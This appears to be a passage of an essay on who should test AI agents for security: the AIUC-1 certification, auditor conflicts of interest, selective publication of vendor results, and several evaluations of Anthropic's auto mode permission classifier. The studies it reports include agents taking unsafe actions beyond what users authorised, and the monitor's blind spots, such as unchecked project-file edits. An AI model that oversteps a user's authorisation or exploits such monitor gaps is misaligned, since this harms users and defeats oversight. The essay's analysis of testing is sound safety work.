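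Several firms offer the audit. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. BSI says it assesses the vendor's governance, policies and operational controls. Auditors therefore have much better access than outside researchers, though the number of prompts doesn't show how many scenarios they covered.

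According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, audits are annual and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. The standard also requires outside testing for certain harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Quarterly testing is a strength for products that change so often, but an agent that gets a new model the week after a test could run for nearly three months before the next one.

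The public sees only a small part of this evidence. A certified vendor can display a trustmark, and the Cloud Security Alliance recognises certified companies in its public STAR Registry. A trustmark contains no attack success rate, so it can't show which of two certified agents is harder to hijack. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the certificate covers, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A certificate also doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard. Adversa AI points out that a certified agent may have no operating-system sandbox.

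The scheme's incentives are its weakest point. The vendor pays, chooses the auditor and decides which product counts as the agent. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and sells no advice. That removes one conflict of interest, but a vendor that finds Schellman too strict can still hire another auditor the next year. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where the rated companies pay the agencies, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

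AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause losses. This is a serious argument, and the rating agencies had no comparable stake, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. An insurer that pays every claim itself has good reason to test hard, while one that earns a commission and passes the risk to another company has much less reason to. Certification fees also arrive immediately, but large claims may take years.

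### Evidence on who pays

The best experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of plants and kept it for the rest.

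Under the old system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the new system, the regulator assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other engineers remeasured some of the emissions, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants cut their pollution.

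The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can distort their findings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. It also changed who chose the auditor, whether anyone checked the work and how accuracy affected pay. Paying auditors from a central fund without repeating their measurements might have achieved much less. It is also uncertain whether the result applies to AI agents. A pollution reading has a true value that another engineer can measure the next day, whereas the result of an attack test depends on the testers' skill and imagination, so a tester who makes little effort can truthfully report that no attacks succeeded.

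The repeat measurements would be the easiest part to copy. A certifier could have a second, randomly chosen team retest one in ten certified agents with new attacks, then publish how often the two teams disagreed. A firm that expects such a check has less to gain from an easy test.

### The case for and against vendor testing

Vendors have information that outsiders lack. For example, only Anthropic could grade real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Vendors can also test an unreleased version and fix what they find before customers are at risk. Outside results often arrive late. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Codex and Claude Code that were current on 17 July, but by the time Anthropic published on 7 August, OpenAI had already replaced its reviewer.

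Some vendors also publish information that makes them look bad. Anthropic published the results of Gray Swan's stronger attacker and disclosed its own mislabelled test runs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Outsiders might never have obtained some of this information, and dismissing all vendor testing would mean discarding it.

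The main argument against relying on vendors is that outsiders don't know which results they left out. Suppose attacks succeed against an agent 4% of the time, and its vendor orders five tests of 100 independent attempts each. A single test has a 9% chance of finding at most one success, but there is a 37% chance that at least one of the five will. If the vendor publishes only that test, every number in it will be accurate, but the published rate will be at most a quarter of the true one. Hiring five outside firms would not help if the vendor still chose which report to release. Announcing each test and its method before it starts would prevent this selective publication more reliably than changing who pays.

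Vendors also choose what to compare their product with. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". People protecting their own files might do better, but they would have to reject dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode, so auto mode probably still blocks more of the obviously dangerous commands than they would.

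### Has anyone rated the same agents both ways?

No study appears to have had vendors and outsiders separately rate the same agents under comparable conditions. The closest evidence comes from several tests of auto mode, each of which measured the share of dangerous actions it failed to block. One of these, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), was conducted by university researchers and describes itself as the first independent evaluation of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests.

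| Who ran the test | What counted as dangerous | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Vendor, with paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | 11% |
| Outside company working with the vendor | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| University researchers | Actions beyond what an ambiguous request allowed | 81% |

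The tests differed in much more than who ran them, so the table alone doesn't show that vendors understate their failures. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target often wasn't, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of the unsafe actions through.

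Part of the failure came from the product's design. Auto mode did not check edits to files inside the user's project, on the grounds that users can review and undo them. Those edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. It also wrongly blocked 19.8% of all safe actions, whereas Anthropic had reported 0.4% for real traffic.

Ji and colleagues say their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's and attribute the gap to a difference in workload, not an error by Anthropic. Their test did not cover prompt injection. They published in April, before Anthropic announced the improvements it made with Apollo, so the August version might do better on the same requests. Their judge was itself a Claude model, although a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

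Their test shows how little an outside check can cost. Model use for all 128 requests cost $16.09, and the runs took about six hours. They found the unchecked file edits with ordinary access to a public product. For a product like this, the larger expense is probably the researchers' time spent writing scenarios and deciding what the user had authorised.

Measuring how the choice of who hires the tester affects results would require holding everything else constant. For each of, say, 20 agents, one team hired by the vendor and another paid from a common fund could test the same frozen version, with the same budget, threat model and definition of a successful attack. Each team would submit its results before seeing the other's. Different agents would be tested by different pairs of teams, so that one firm's skill didn't decide the outcome. If neither arrangement tended to produce lower attack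 success rates, the vendor-hired team would report the lower rate for about half of the agents. It would have to do so for at least 15 of the 20 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.
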